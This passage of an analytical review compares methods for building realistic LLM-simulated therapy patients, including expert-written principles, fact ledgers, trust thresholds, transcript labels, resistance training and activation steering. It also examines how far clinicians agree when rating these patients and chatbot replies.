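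However, two features of the session could have made 0.31 an underestimate of the benefit. The constitution was empty when the second chat began and grew as it went on, so some early replies in the transcripts "with principles" probably came from a prompt with few or no principles. The finished patient's prompt would include the full constitution from a trainee's first message. The researchers also stopped the counselors before their conversations had ended naturally, when some faults were probably still uncorrected.

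### How certain the gains are

The researchers analyzed the third-party ratings with a mixed-effects model, which separates the effect of the principles from differences between patients and between raters. It can be written as

rating = a + βT + patient + rater + error,

where a is a constant and T is 1 for the version with principles and 0 for the scenario-only version. The patient term allows for scenarios that work well in both versions, and the rater term for how strict each rater is. The estimate of β is the gain in the table. Because every rater judged every pair, it is simply the average difference between the two versions.

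The model assumes that principles have the same effect on every patient, but some of the 25 constitutions were probably much better than others. If a constitution is poor, all five raters are likely to see a smaller gain for that patient, so their comparisons are not independent. Treating them as independent doesn't change the average gain but can make it seem more certain than it is. Ignoring differences between raters can have the same effect, since one may value hesitation and short replies more than another. The five raters agreed only weakly about which version was better.

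Both studies also tested six measures at once, which increases the chance that at least one will appear significant by luck. A simple and rather strict correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by six, so a result counts only if its p-value is below about 0.008. Four of the authors' five significant gains would then fail, as would the third-party gains in authenticity and recommendation. At least three of CARE-Bench's six gains would pass, including authenticity. The correction is too severe here because the six measures overlap and nearly all of them moved in the same direction. Still, it shows that the results support a general improvement better than they support any single figure in the table.

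The third-party ratings showed no significant gain in difficulty, but this is not strong evidence that principles had no effect on it. Louie and colleagues chose five raters because simulations suggested that this would give at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 0.52 points. All six gains were smaller than that, so the study could easily have missed a real gain of 0.22 points.

### Other differences between the two prompts

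The patients with principles also had the adherence check, but Louie and colleagues do not say whether the scenario-only patients had it. If the scenario-only patients did not, the comparison measures the combined effect of the principles and the check.

Counselors complained that scenario-only patients announced their feelings outright, which suggests that these patients may have lacked the check, since its rewriting prompt forbids this. The complaint doesn't prove that the check was missing, because a patient with the check could still have named its feelings whenever a draft passed all the questions. But it does mean that an instruction written by the researchers could have fixed a fault that the study credits the counselors with fixing.

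The check may account for part of the gain, because it improved some replies when the researchers tested it separately. But the prompts in that test already contained principles, so the result does not show how much the check would improve a scenario-only patient.

Brevity is another possible explanation. Fourteen of the 25 patients had principles about being concise and not sharing too much, and replies became about a third shorter on average. A developer could get much of that effect by adding one line about length to a scenario-only prompt, without consulting an expert. Nobody has compared such a prompt with a full constitution. If it did nearly as well, most of the expert's other rules would add little that raters notice.

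CARE-Bench offers some evidence that brevity does not explain the whole gain. Its basic prompt already includes the shared rule about brevity and a speaking style for each patient. Wang and colleagues do not specify whether the "profile only" patients kept these instructions, but the one example they print suggests that these patients' replies were short. In that example, the principles made the patient more emotional and more talkative. Without them, he answers the counselor's first question with "Lately, I've been arguing with my wife a lot." With them, he adds that married life feels dull and that he is frustrated, and his next reply is also about twice as long as it is without them.

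If the "profile only" patients lacked the general rules and speaking styles, CARE-Bench's gains would include the effect of those instructions. The speaking styles also came from psychologists, so the comparison would still measure the value of expert guidance, but not the value of principles alone. The gains could also include the effect of the adherence check, since the paper does not report whether the "profile only" patients had it.

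### What CARE-Bench adds

CARE-Bench avoids two of Roleplay-doh's problems. Its principles were complete before the evaluation began, so an unfinished constitution cannot have reduced the gain. Its raters also held new conversations instead of reading ones in which somebody had been revising the patient, so the gain cannot come from discarded replies. The study used a different language, a different model and patients drawn from published cases, yet its average gain on the four shared measures matched that of Roleplay-doh's third-party raters. This makes it less likely that the effect depends on GPT-4 or on the habits of one group of American counselors.

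The comparison has other weaknesses, which are hard to judge because Wang and colleagues do not report which statistical test they used, which version the two raters talked to first, or whether the raters knew which version it was. A rater who always talked to the version with principles second, and knew which version it was, would have some of the same reasons to favor it as the raters in Roleplay-doh had.

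The paper also does not specify whether the two raters were among the ten psychologists who wrote the principles. If they were, and the researchers assigned profiles at random, each would have helped write the principles for about ten of the 50 patients they judged, and might have favored those patients. With only two raters, one person's taste can also strongly affect the averages, however many patients they talk to.

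The similar gains in the two studies are reassuring mainly where the studies' flaws differ. Roleplay-doh might have benefited from replies that had survived a counselor's review, but CARE-Bench could not have. Knowing the condition might have influenced CARE-Bench's raters, while Roleplay-doh's third-party raters at least saw no labels. In both studies, the adherence check could have raised the result, as could the raters' ability to recognize a patient that someone had improved. The evidence therefore supports a modest benefit, of roughly a third of a point, from expert principles combined with an automatic check, but it does not show how much each part contributes.

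### How good the scenario is

The gain from principles also depends on how much the scenario-only prompt contains. Roleplay-doh's published example scenarios are three to five sentences long. One describes a person who feels abandoned after the holidays, is not talking to their parents and has no interest in making peace. It gives the model a situation and a mood but specifies almost nothing else about the person.

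A better description can improve a simulated patient without any principles. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) compared patients built from structured profiles with patients given the same raw clinical case and an instruction to play the role. Two experts interviewed patients based on 30 cases, and each expert met only one version of each case. They rated the patients with structured profiles higher on all eight measures, with the largest gains in patient-like expression and in realistic disclosure and insight. They flagged at least one error in 4 of the 30 interviews with structured-profile patients, compared with 16 of the 30 with raw-case patients. These faults are among those that counselors tried to correct with principles.

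CARE-Bench's profiles draw on published cases and are far more detailed than Roleplay-doh's scenarios, yet adding principles improved authenticity more in CARE-Bench. Scenario-only patients scored 5.85 in CARE-Bench and 5.32 with Roleplay-doh's third-party raters. Principles raised these scores by 0.40 and 0.31, respectively. The comparison is rough because the two groups of raters may have used the scale differently, but it suggests that rules about behavior add something that even a good case description leaves out.

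Experts can also write the description and the behavioral instructions in advance, without reacting to a model's replies. For *Patient-Ψ* (Wang, Milani and colleagues, 2024), two clinical psychologists created 106 *cognitive models*, which are structured accounts, used in cognitive behavioral therapy, of how a patient's history and beliefs lead to particular thoughts, emotions and behavior. The psychologists also developed instructions for six conversational styles, including reserved, upset and "agreeable to a fault". GPT-4 then played a patient with one cognitive model and one style.

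Twenty mental-health practitioners compared Patient-Ψ with GPT-4 given only a general description of someone with depression or anxiety. They used both systems in random order and rated their preference from −2 to 2, with positive numbers favoring Patient-Ψ. The average rating was 1.3 for conversational style, 1.1 for emotional states and 0.6 for unhealthy patterns of thought. One expert felt that talking to plain GPT-4 was "almost like doing therapy with a therapist".

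The largest advantage was in how the patients talked, which many of Roleplay-doh's principles also address. But the plain version was not given an individual case, so the study does not show what the style instructions would add to a detailed scenario. Patient-Ψ is best understood as a strong prompt that already contains a good deal of expert guidance, which makes it a harder baseline for new methods than a scenario alone. In *PatientAct*, Sabour and colleagues ranked it second on most measures, ahead of two systems that update the patient's state during the conversation.

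### PatientHub's variant without expert principles

*PatientHub* (Sabour, Ng and Huang, 2026) makes such a comparison using Ψ-Doh, a variant of Patient-Ψ named after Roleplay-doh. Ψ-Doh drafts a reply, evaluates it for consistency, realism and usefulness in training, and rewrites it if necessary. It borrows the idea of an automatic check from Roleplay-doh, but the criteria come from the researchers. The paper does not describe any experts reacting to the patient or any rules derived from their reactions, so the result cannot show whether expert principles help.

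The researchers ran conversations between 20 patient profiles and two AI therapists, one practising CBT normally and the other instructed to be dismissive and unprofessional. GPT-4o then rated each patient from 1 to 5 on nine aspects. With the normal therapist, Ψ-Doh scored higher than Patient-Ψ for appropriate resistance (3.40 compared with 3.15, a total difference of five points over 20 conversations) but lower on six of the nine aspects. The extra steps raised the cost of a session from $0.07 to $0.24.

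In the paper's August 2026 revision, Ψ-Doh also estimates how much the patient trusts the therapist, and the figures differ. Appropriate resistance with the normal therapist rises from 2.44 to 3.22, and the cost of a session rises from $0.05 to $0.15. With the bad therapist, naturalness falls from 3.94 to 2.96, whereas it rose from 3.55 to 3.80 in the earlier version. The revised paper treats the results as differences in behavior rather than improvements. Such a large reversal in naturalness suggests the scores depend heavily on details of the variant and the evaluation.

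The judge is also a problem. In the earlier version, Ψ-Doh revised its replies to meet the same criteria that the judge later scored, and GPT-4o did the acting, revising and judging. Sabour and colleagues acknowledge that a model may favor its own way of writing and that its ratings may reflect superficial features such as length. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the conversations from their expert study of Patient-Ψ, it gave its highest scores to plain GPT-4, which the experts had found less realistic. Such a judge could penalize the hesitant, incomplete replies that expert principles are supposed to produce.

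PatientHub's own version of Roleplay-doh does use the counselors' principles. In the earlier paper, it scored below Patient-Ψ on all nine aspects with the normal therapist and on seven of the nine with the bad one. This test is not fair either. According to PatientHub's documentation, the software combines the principles with patient profiles from Patient-Ψ, although the counselors did not write the principles for those profiles, and it picks one principle at random for each turn. One set of principles in its library includes both a rule to state the main issue without unnecessary detail and a rule to give more detailed examples. A model that sees both rules can try to balance them, but a model that sees only one per turn may be terse in one reply and long-winded in the next.

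## Other ways to make a simulated patient realistic

A bare scenario is a weak baseline for testing expert principles. Developers can also restructure the case, control how much the patient reveals, copy the course of real sessions, train the model to resist, or alter its internal activity. Six systems published in 2026 use these methods, and raters gave each the highest score for realism in its own study. None of the studies compared its system with principles that experts wrote for the same patients. Two did include Roleplay-doh, but one used the researchers' own principles and the other described no expert feedback.

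### Controlling what the patient reveals

PsyCPG, the method behind the structured profiles in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, works mainly on the case description. A model turns a psychiatric record into a life story, adding personality traits and a social background. A second model call checks the story against the record and extracts a *fact ledger*. For each fact, the ledger specifies whether the patient may volunteer it, mention it when the topic comes up, reveal it only when asked directly, or withhold it at first. The researchers kept 212 profiles from 320 cases after filtering for quality.

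The two experts who interviewed these patients did not know which version they were talking to. Patients played from the raw record disclosed too much in 11 of 30 interviews and sounded artificial in 12. With the profiles, those counts fell to 3 and 2, and authenticity rose from 3.47 to 4.50 out of 5. Both versions ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, so even a 2026 model can disclose too much when given only a clinical record and an instruction to act. The experts' first diagnosis also matched the intended one more often with the profiles (29 cases compared with 24), but the profile generator knew the diagnosis and may have made the symptoms more typical than they were in the record. The study changed the story, the personality and the disclosure rules together, so it does not show which of them helped.

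The ledger gives each fact a fixed level. In PatientAct, Sabour and colleagues make disclosure depend on how the therapist behaves. The patient's trust is a number from 1 to 4 that starts at 2.5. Each item in the patient's history has a trust threshold, low for trouble getting out of bed and high for a childhood rejection. After every exchange, a model judges how the therapist has affected trust and changes the number by 0.25 or 0.5. If the childhood rejection had a threshold of 3.5, a trainee would need four small gains in trust, or two large ones, before the patient could talk about it.

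If a trainee therapist asks about a sensitive memory too early, the simulated patient resists. The memory stays out of the prompt, and the model receives only a signal that the therapist is approaching a sensitive subject. It then picks one of seven emotional reactions and one of eight behaviors. If the behavior is resistance, it also picks a form, such as giving minimal answers, changing the subject or becoming defensive. A principle like "open up gradually when the therapist shows empathy" is meant to have the same effect, but it leaves the model to judge how much empathy is enough and keeps the memory in the prompt, so the model can reveal it too soon.

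Ten people with a background in psychology rated conversations between the patients and an AI therapist, without knowing which system had produced each one. The table shows some of their average ratings out of 5, including ratings for versions of PatientAct with one part removed.

| Version | Pace of disclosure | Quality of resistance | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatientAct | 4.15 | 3.82 | 4.15 |
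| Without trust thresholds | 3.22 | 2.88 | 3.32 |
| With the whole profile in the prompt | 3.40 | 2.78 | 3.27 |
| Without the reaction and resistance steps | 3.75 | 2.98 | 3.55 |
| Patient-Ψ | 3.65 | 3.02 | 3.52 |

Sabour and colleagues conclude that a good profile contributes more to realism than dynamic mechanisms alone, because Patient-Ψ, whose profile never changes, beat two systems that update the patient's state. But in their ablations, PatientAct scored lower than Patient-Ψ on all three aspects when the prompt contained its whole detailed profile, so detail seems to help only when something stops the model from revealing it all at once.

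On every aspect, the human raters preferred the full PatientAct system, while a language model judging the same systems preferred the version without the reaction and resistance steps. A developer who had tuned PatientAct with that judge would have removed steps that the raters valued.

### Following the course of a real session

*PsyCLIENT* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bases the patient's behavior on transcripts of real counseling. It uses the 324 conversations with more than 30 turns from a set of 550 in Chinese, in which every client message has a label such as "confirming", "defending" or "shifting topic". For each turn, the prompt for the model playing the patient contains the profile, the conversation so far, the label of the real client's message at that point, and an anonymized version of that message.

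Twenty professional counselors talked to simulated patients built in four ways and rated them on a 7-point scale. Overall authenticity averaged 4.50 with the profile alone, 4.82 when the content of the real messages was added, 5.11 when labels such as "defending" were added instead, and 5.64 with both. The labels helped more than the content, even though each is only a word or two. This supports the idea behind expert principles.

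In a separate test, 24 counselors read five-turn excerpts and judged whether the client was human. They identified the full PsyCLIENT patients as AI only about 5 percent of the time, but easily recognized patients with just a profile as AI. However, a patient that copies a real client's moves can look natural in such a short excerpt without responding believably to a trainee over a whole session.

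The labels come in a fixed order. If the real client became defensive at the twelfth turn, the simulated patient is supposed to become defensive then too, whether the trainee has been kind or clumsy. The prompt allows an exception only when the counselor's question strictly requires a different kind of answer. Qiu and colleagues regard this as a strength, because medical examinations use scripted patients so that every student faces the same challenge. It is a serious drawback for practice, because a trainee needs to see the effect of saying something different.

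The researchers also combine any of 120 profiles with any of the 324 sequences, which gives 38,880 patients. Their evidence that any profile fits any sequence is weak. Three counselors looked at examples and gave the highest possible rating each time.

Researchers can also compare simulated patients with real ones. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions*, gave models the questions that doctors had asked in a stomach and bowel clinic and compared the answers with what the patients had said. DeepSeek-V3 matched the patients' wording less closely than the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Refining each reply in three stages, for facts, manner and fluency, brought the small model's wording slightly closer to the patients'. Overlap in wording is a crude measure, but the result is another reason to doubt that larger models necessarily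 simulate patients better.

### Training a model to resist for a reason

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Compliance* that prompts produce only superficial resistance because developers have trained models to be agreeable. They therefore changed the training data. In 1,849 Chinese counseling sessions, they had a model find remarks by the counselor that were likely to provoke the client, such as those touching on a known vulnerability. The model then rewrote the client's next reply, and up to three more turns, so that the client resisted. Each session contains at most one main episode of resistance, and every client reply has a label and a short explanation of the motive behind it.

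The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on these sessions and then used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. Before each reply, the resulting model, ResistClient, generates reasoning about what in the patient's history might cause resistance, then what the patient is feeling now, and finally how to react. Counselors scored each of these steps, the reply, and how well the reply matched the decision about how to react. This match score counts toward both the decision and the reply, so a sensible decision to deflect gets a lower score if the patient then cooperates.

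Counselors rated full sessions between an AI therapist and four kinds of patient, three of which appear below. ConsistentMI, an earlier system, makes patients difficult by setting their receptivity low.

| Patient | Cooperative replies | Realism (0 to 3) | Consistency with the profile (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-Ψ | 88% | 1.87 | 1.32 |
| ConsistentMI | 62% | 2.01 | 1.83 |
| ResistClient | 61% | 2.39 | 1.75 |

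ConsistentMI and ResistClient resisted about equally often, but the counselors found ResistClient much more realistic. Liu and colleagues attribute this to ResistClient's more varied resistance, as ConsistentMI repeated the same kind of reluctance. How often a simulated patient resists is therefore a poor target by itself.

However, the raters were not independent, because the same four counselors checked the labels, scored the reasoning for training and evaluated the finished systems. ResistClient was trained to match their idea of good resistance, so their ratings favor it for much the same reason that counselors' ratings favor patients built from their own principles.

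### Steering the model's internal activity

Some conditions are hard to describe as a set of reactions. A person with dementia may lose track of the conversation at any point, whatever the therapist does. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt*, simulate such patients with *activation steering*, which changes the numbers a model computes as it writes. Their system, StsPatient, covers problems with memory, attention, processing speed, reasoning and social understanding.

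For each problem, GPT-5 wrote about a thousand contrasting examples. When a clinician asks about breakfast, for instance, the healthy patient remembers oatmeal at eight, while the impaired one wonders, "maybe toast? Or was that yesterday?" The researchers ran both kinds of text through Qwen3-8B, recorded its internal activity at one layer, and averaged the differences. The result is a list of numbers, v, that points from healthy speech toward impaired speech. As the model writes each token, the system changes the activity h at that layer to

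h′ = h + zαv,

where α is a fixed strength and z is 1 with probability s and 0 otherwise. The developer sets s to control severity. At 0.2, the system nudges about one token in five toward impairment, and at 0.8 about four in five.

Steering gives much finer control over severity than describing it in a prompt. Raters who saw mild, moderate and severe versions of a patient ranked them by severity with an average accuracy of 0.92. For problems with reasoning, accuracy was 0.93, compared with 0.50 when a prompt described the severity. At high settings, simulated patients with severe problems in social understanding sometimes became abusive, and the researchers recommend a safety filter.

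Zhang and colleagues also built patients with Roleplay-doh, including its adherence check. Graduate students played the therapist and rated one another's conversations.

| Patient | Model | Raters recognized the intended problem | Authenticity (out of 5) | Training value (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StsPatient | Qwen3-8B | 82% | 3.94 | 4.23 |
| Roleplay-doh | Qwen3-8B | 64% | 3.60 | 3.56 |
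| Roleplay-doh | GPT-5 | 70% | 3.76 | 3.88 |

The comparison shows that steering a small model can beat giving principles to a much larger one, but the principles did not come from experts. The researchers supplied the feedback themselves, over 20 exchanges for each type of problem. The five raters had studied background material on cognitive impairment, but the paper does not describe them as clinicians. A nurse from a dementia ward might have written better principles, and might also have disagreed with GPT-5's representation of how such patients talk.

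### An unlabeled comparison of four simulators

Li, Narang and colleagues ran the closest thing to a fair comparison of simulated patients, published in November 2026 as *SimAI*. They asked 30 mental-health professionals and trainees to each write a profile of a patient with a condition they knew how to treat. Each participant then interviewed four simulated patients based on that profile, for 15 minutes each, in random order and without knowing which system was which. The systems were SimAI, Roleplay-doh, Patient-Ψ and Eeyore, the model trained on conversations with people who have depression.

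SimAI has two trained models. The first turns a profile into a network of causes, in which anxiety might lead to difficulty concentrating and missed work might make other symptoms worse. The second uses this network to play the patient, who does not recognize some of the links at first. During training, the first model also tries to reconstruct the network from the conversation alone. The researchers then train the second model to prefer conversations that make this reconstruction more accurate.

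Participants gave SimAI the highest average ratings for authenticity (4.60 out of 5) and readiness for training (4.40). One praised its short, exhausted answers, such as "Numb" and "Not sure". It scored lower than the best of the other systems on staying in role (3.87 against 4.47) and challenging the counselor (3.63 against 3.90). Li and colleagues suggest that a patient with more varied behavior may seem less consistent. In automatic tests, SimAI's patients did vary most between conversations that started from the same short profile, while Roleplay-doh's stayed closest to the profile.

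All four systems started from a scenario that a participant had written, which is a strength of the design. But the description of the study does not include a step where participants criticized Roleplay-doh's replies and turned their criticisms into rules. Without that step, the test leaves out the part of Roleplay-doh that uses the expert's knowledge of behavior. SimAI's lead therefore does not show that it would beat a patient with a constitution written for that case.

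### Requirements and possible combinations

Comparing scores across studies does not show whether these methods work better than principles. On 7-point scales, PsyCLIENT's labels and content raised authenticity by 1.14 points, while principles raised it by 0.31 among Roleplay-doh's third-party raters. But PsyCLIENT's profile-only patients started at 4.50 and Roleplay-doh's scenario-only patients at 5.32, so PsyCLIENT had more room to improve. It is easier to compare what the methods require and what they control.

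| Method | Material and access | Expert work | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert principles | A scenario and any capable model | Feedback on each patient | Reactions that the expert thought to describe |
| PsyCPG | Clinical records | None for each new profile | What the patient knows and how readily they share it |
| PatientAct | A case history based on clinical theory, and extra processing at every turn | Help with writing the initial situations | When the patient opens up and how they resist |
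| PsyCLIENT | Labeled transcripts of real sessions | Two counselors to write profiles | The order of the patient's moves |
| ResistClient | Transcripts and training | Four counselors to check labels and score reasoning | When and why the patient resists |
| StsPatient | Generated examples and access to the model's internal activity | None | The type and severity of an impairment |
| SimAI | Published case reports and training | Clinicians to decide which links patients may overlook | How the patient's problems affect one another |

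Of the methods in this section, only principles let a counselor correct one patient's behavior and see the result in the next reply. They work less well for anything that requires keeping a count during the conversation or adjusting a setting by degree, so it makes sense to combine them with some of the other methods.

PsyCPG is the easiest to add, because it improves the scenario without changing the rest of the prompt. PatientAct's trust level could supply the clear conditions that many principles lack. For example, an expert could write that the patient jokes when asked about her mother while trust is below 3. This would take little programming, since Sabour and colleagues needed only 72 lines of code to add a trust estimate and a self-check to Patient-Ψ when they built Ψ-Doh. Someone would still have to make sure that the principles and the thresholds agree.

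Principles are harder to combine with PsyCLIENT, because its label might require the patient to confirm something when a principle requires hesitation. Principles could instead describe how the patient makes each move, such as how this particular patient defends himself, while the transcript determines which move he makes. With ResistClient, counselors could use their principles as the standard for scoring the model's reasoning.

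A simulated patient with dementia who distrusts doctors could combine steering, which suits a constant impairment, with principles, which suit reactions to what the therapist does. The developer would need an open model and would have to rewrite the adherence check. Roleplay-doh's check tests whether each reply is consistent with the conversation so far, so it would "correct" a patient who is supposed to have forgotten that conversation. The check should also run with steering switched off, so that the impaired model isn't evaluating its own replies.

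## Using one expert's principles with other raters

Counselors who had not written a simulated patient's principles still rated patients with principles slightly higher on average, but they disagreed about which patients had improved. Such disagreement matters in a training program, where several teachers may have to share one patient. Adding raters will solve the problem if the disagreement is mostly noise. But if the teachers hold different views of how patients behave or what makes practice useful, adding raters will only produce a steadier average that may suit none of them.

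### How far the counselors agreed

Louie and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha for the five third-party raters, both for which version of a patient each rater preferred and for how many points separated the two versions.

| Measure | Which version was better | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed in role | 0.046 | 0.023 |
| Challenged the counselor | 0.085 | 0.041 |
| Authentic | 0.089 | 0.043 |
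| Resembled a typical case | 0.148 | 0.076 |
| Ready for use in training | 0.209 | 0.075 |
| Would recommend to novices | 0.232 | 0.082 |

An alpha of 0.089 means the raters disagreed about authenticity 91 percent as much as they would have by chance. Their agreement about whether to recommend a patient was somewhat higher but still weak.

These figures are consistent with the average gain. If each rater preferred the version with principles for a random 80 percent of the patients, the average would clearly favor principles, yet alpha would be about 0. Raters can all favor principles in general and still disagree about which constitutions are good, but a program that has to choose among 25 patients needs agreement about specific constitutions.

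Measured agreement can also depend heavily on the choice of coefficient. In *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of chatbots that explain discharge instructions to hospital patients, physicians rated the quality of conversations. Their agreement was 0.87 by Gwet's AC2, which stays high when raters give most items similar scores, but the correlation between their rankings was only 0.21. The physicians agreed that the conversations were generally good but agreed little on which were better.

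Louie and colleagues read the raters' explanations in cases where they disagreed, and found that the raters had usually noticed the same behavior. For one patient, two raters both observed that the scenario-only version resolved its problems too quickly, while the version with principles left the counselor room to explore. But one of them preferred the scenario-only version, finding it more expressive and realistic and the version with principles formulaic and robotic. The expert who created the patient had praised the version with principles because it "talks like an actual person would" and balanced detail with brevity. Its replies averaged 113 tokens, compared with 255 without principles. The rater may have found the short replies mechanical even though the expert found them natural.

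### What the counselors wrote

Two of the researchers sorted the 123 principles into themes. The table shows how many of the 25 patients had at least one principle on each theme, with a paraphrased example.

| Theme | Patients | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Show emotions in detail | 19 | Give specific symptoms when describing a struggle |
| Be concise and don't share too much | 14 | Leave things open so that the conversation goes back and forth |
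| Hesitate to seek help at first | 14 | Doubt that seeking help will work |
| Look for solutions and show growing insight | 12 | Propose practical steps |
| Be less self-aware and more disorganized | 9 | Show mixed feelings instead of a clear decision |
| Use everyday language | 7 | Use slang and imperfect grammar |
| Share feelings without seeking solutions | 3 | When feeling stuck, talk about the emotion, not a way out |

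Louie and colleagues point out two contradictions. Fourteen patients were supposed to be concise and direct, but nine were supposed to be disorganized and conflicted. Twelve were supposed to seek solutions, and three not to. They conclude that a single set of principles cannot define a realistic patient.

Some of these principles only seem to conflict. "I don't know. Maybe. It's stupid" is both short and disorganized. Individual counselors also asked for seemingly opposite things. Of the 25 patients, 19 had principles about detail and 14 about brevity, so at least eight had both. At least one patient both hesitated to seek help and looked for solutions, which makes sense for someone who is wary at first and then warms to the conversation. Specifying when each rule applies can reconcile them.

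The disagreement about solutions is harder to reconcile, because a patient who has just admitted to feeling stuck either asks for advice or doesn't. But both rules may be accurate, since the counselors wrote them about different people.

### Different patients, different training or noise

Memory explains the contradictions between constitutions well, since each counselor recreated a different person. It may also explain some of the disagreement among the third-party raters, who had to judge whether a patient behaved like "typical clients". A counselor who mostly sees students will have a different idea of what is typical from one who works in a crisis agency.

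Training could matter as much. The 25 people who wrote principles in Roleplay-doh ranged from a licensed therapist with over 20 years of experience to peer counselors with three months of classroom training. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?*, peer supporters and experts rated a simulated client on the same scales. Their realism ratings had a correlation of only 0.18, and their agreement on naturalness was below chance (a kappa of −0.24, on a scale like alpha's). Peer supporters consistently gave higher ratings, by up to four points. Clinicians may therefore rate a simulated patient lower than the peer counselors who built and approved it.

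Finally, some of the disagreement is probably noise, since a rater may score the same transcript differently on another day. Averaging helps with this. If single raters have a reliability of r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), counseling experts rated simulated Japanese sessions between an AI counselor and an AI client. On four of five scales, the ICC for a single expert was between 0.20 and 0.26. Eight to ten experts rated each session, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives an ICC of about 0.67 to 0.78 for the average of that many ratings. A panel's average can therefore rank sessions fairly consistently even though any two experts on the panel barely agree.

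The fifth scale rated how the AI counselor handled a client's arguments against change, and its single-rater agreement figure was 0.03. The experts found the clients compliant and repetitive, with so little resistance that there was hardly anything to rate. Low agreement can therefore also come from material that doesn't vary enough.

If the alpha of 0.089 for authenticity is treated as r, the average of Roleplay-doh's five raters has a reliability of about 0.33, and a reliability of 0.8 would take around forty raters. But averaging recovers a shared opinion only if the raters have one. If half of them prefer terse patients and half prefer expressive ones, forty raters will give a stable average that mainly reflects the sizes of the two groups. Asking the same counselors to rate some transcripts twice would distinguish disagreement from carelessness, because a rater who disagrees with her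 colleagues would still repeat her own scores. Louie and colleagues report no repeat ratings.

Raters do not always disagree this much about realism. The human raters in *PatientAct* agreed more about realism and emotional authenticity than about coherence, disclosure or resistance. Large differences are easier to agree on, and these raters were comparing different systems, some of them clearly weaker, whereas Roleplay-doh's raters had to choose between two versions of one patient.

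### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of why experts disagree, though it studies chatbots that give help rather than simulated patients. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies that four language models had written to invented messages about mental-health problems. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising together. They then independently scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it.

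The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and researchers commonly treat anything below 0.40 as poor. Agreement was best on active listening and worst on boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply explains the limits of an AI and recommends professional help. The ICC for the average of all three psychiatrists' ratings was still only 0.22 to 0.56, depending on the quality being rated.

In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Expert A first considered whether a reply could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether the person would seek help, because someone may close the chat after a safe but cold reply. Expert C emphasized cultural context and how little a chatbot knows about its users.

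The scores for boundaries show how such priorities can produce disagreement. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that A scored 4. C gave high scores only when the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A gave them to replies that suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which neither psychiatrist chose and which the rubric defines as a partial disclaimer in a reply that is still somewhat too directive.

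The rubric contributed to the problem. A score of 4 required both a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care when needed, while a 2 meant the reply had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment. A reply that recommends a doctor but doesn't mention being an AI fits neither description. With two separate questions, A and C could have agreed on what the reply contained while disagreeing about whether it needed a disclaimer.

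Jafari and colleagues argue that the disagreement is principled, and that longer calibration would risk measuring conformity instead of independent judgment. The evidence for this is strong on boundaries but weaker elsewhere. The interviews took place after the ratings, so the psychiatrists may have found reasons for scores they had already given. Each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so the study could not measure how consistently each would score the same reply. With only three psychiatrists, it also cannot separate the influence of a clinical school from one person's habits.

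C gave the highest scores on the two harm scales (4.73 and 4.78). The rubric defines 5 as no foreseeable harm, so by that definition C rated the replies as safer than the other raters did, but the researchers interpret the scores as showing that C saw the most potential for harm. Scores so close to the top also leave little variation between replies, which lowers the ICC even when raters hold similar views.

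The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies to suicidal people (their scores deviated from the average by 0.60 points) than about replies concerning attention disorders (0.46 points). But clinicians in another study agreed well about suicide risk, so the subject alone does not explain the disagreement.

### Why narrower questions produce more agreement

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested VERA-MH, a method for evaluating how safely chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. Six clinicians rated 90 conversations between a chatbot and a simulated user, with three clinicians rating each conversation. Agreement between raters had an alpha of 0.77, and the three clinicians were unanimous on 336 of 450 ratings.

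The clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items instead of scoring broad qualities. The items were based on criteria such as whether the chatbot had asked a clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts. The clinicians received training beforehand and feedback after every 30 conversations. The rubric had already settled the issue that divided A and C. It classes a chatbot's failure to remind users that it is an AI as suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm, so the clinicians only had to notice whether the reminder was there.

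The alpha of 0.77 therefore shows that clinicians can apply a standard consistently, but not that they would have chosen the same standard. All six also worked for the same company, Spring Health. In 27.5 percent of their 229 disagreements, one clinician chose "Best Practice" and another chose "High Potential for Harm".

Two other studies compared agreement across several questions about emotional support. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three communication experts rate 200 conversations on 21 aspects of empathy, with little or no training. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had two raters from a professional counseling program judge 60 chatbot replies. The table gives weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that counts large disagreements more than small ones.

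| What the experts judged | Study | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Comforting the person ("Soothe") | Chi and colleagues | 0.80 |
| Giving practical advice | Kumar and colleagues | 0.77 |
| Exploring the person's experiences and feelings | Kumar and colleagues | 0.76 |
| Offering another way to see the situation ("Reframe") | Chi and colleagues | 0.69 |
| Paraphrasing to show understanding | Kumar and colleagues | 0.43 |
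| Agreeing with the person's view of events ("Endorse") | Chi and colleagues | 0.40 |
| Communicating an understanding of the person's feelings | Kumar and colleagues | 0.29 |

Kumar and colleagues' explanation for the pattern is that raters can see a question or a piece of advice in the text but have to infer understanding. This does not account for their experts also agreeing fairly well (0.55 to 0.65) on whether a reply would make someone feel understood, validated or seen.

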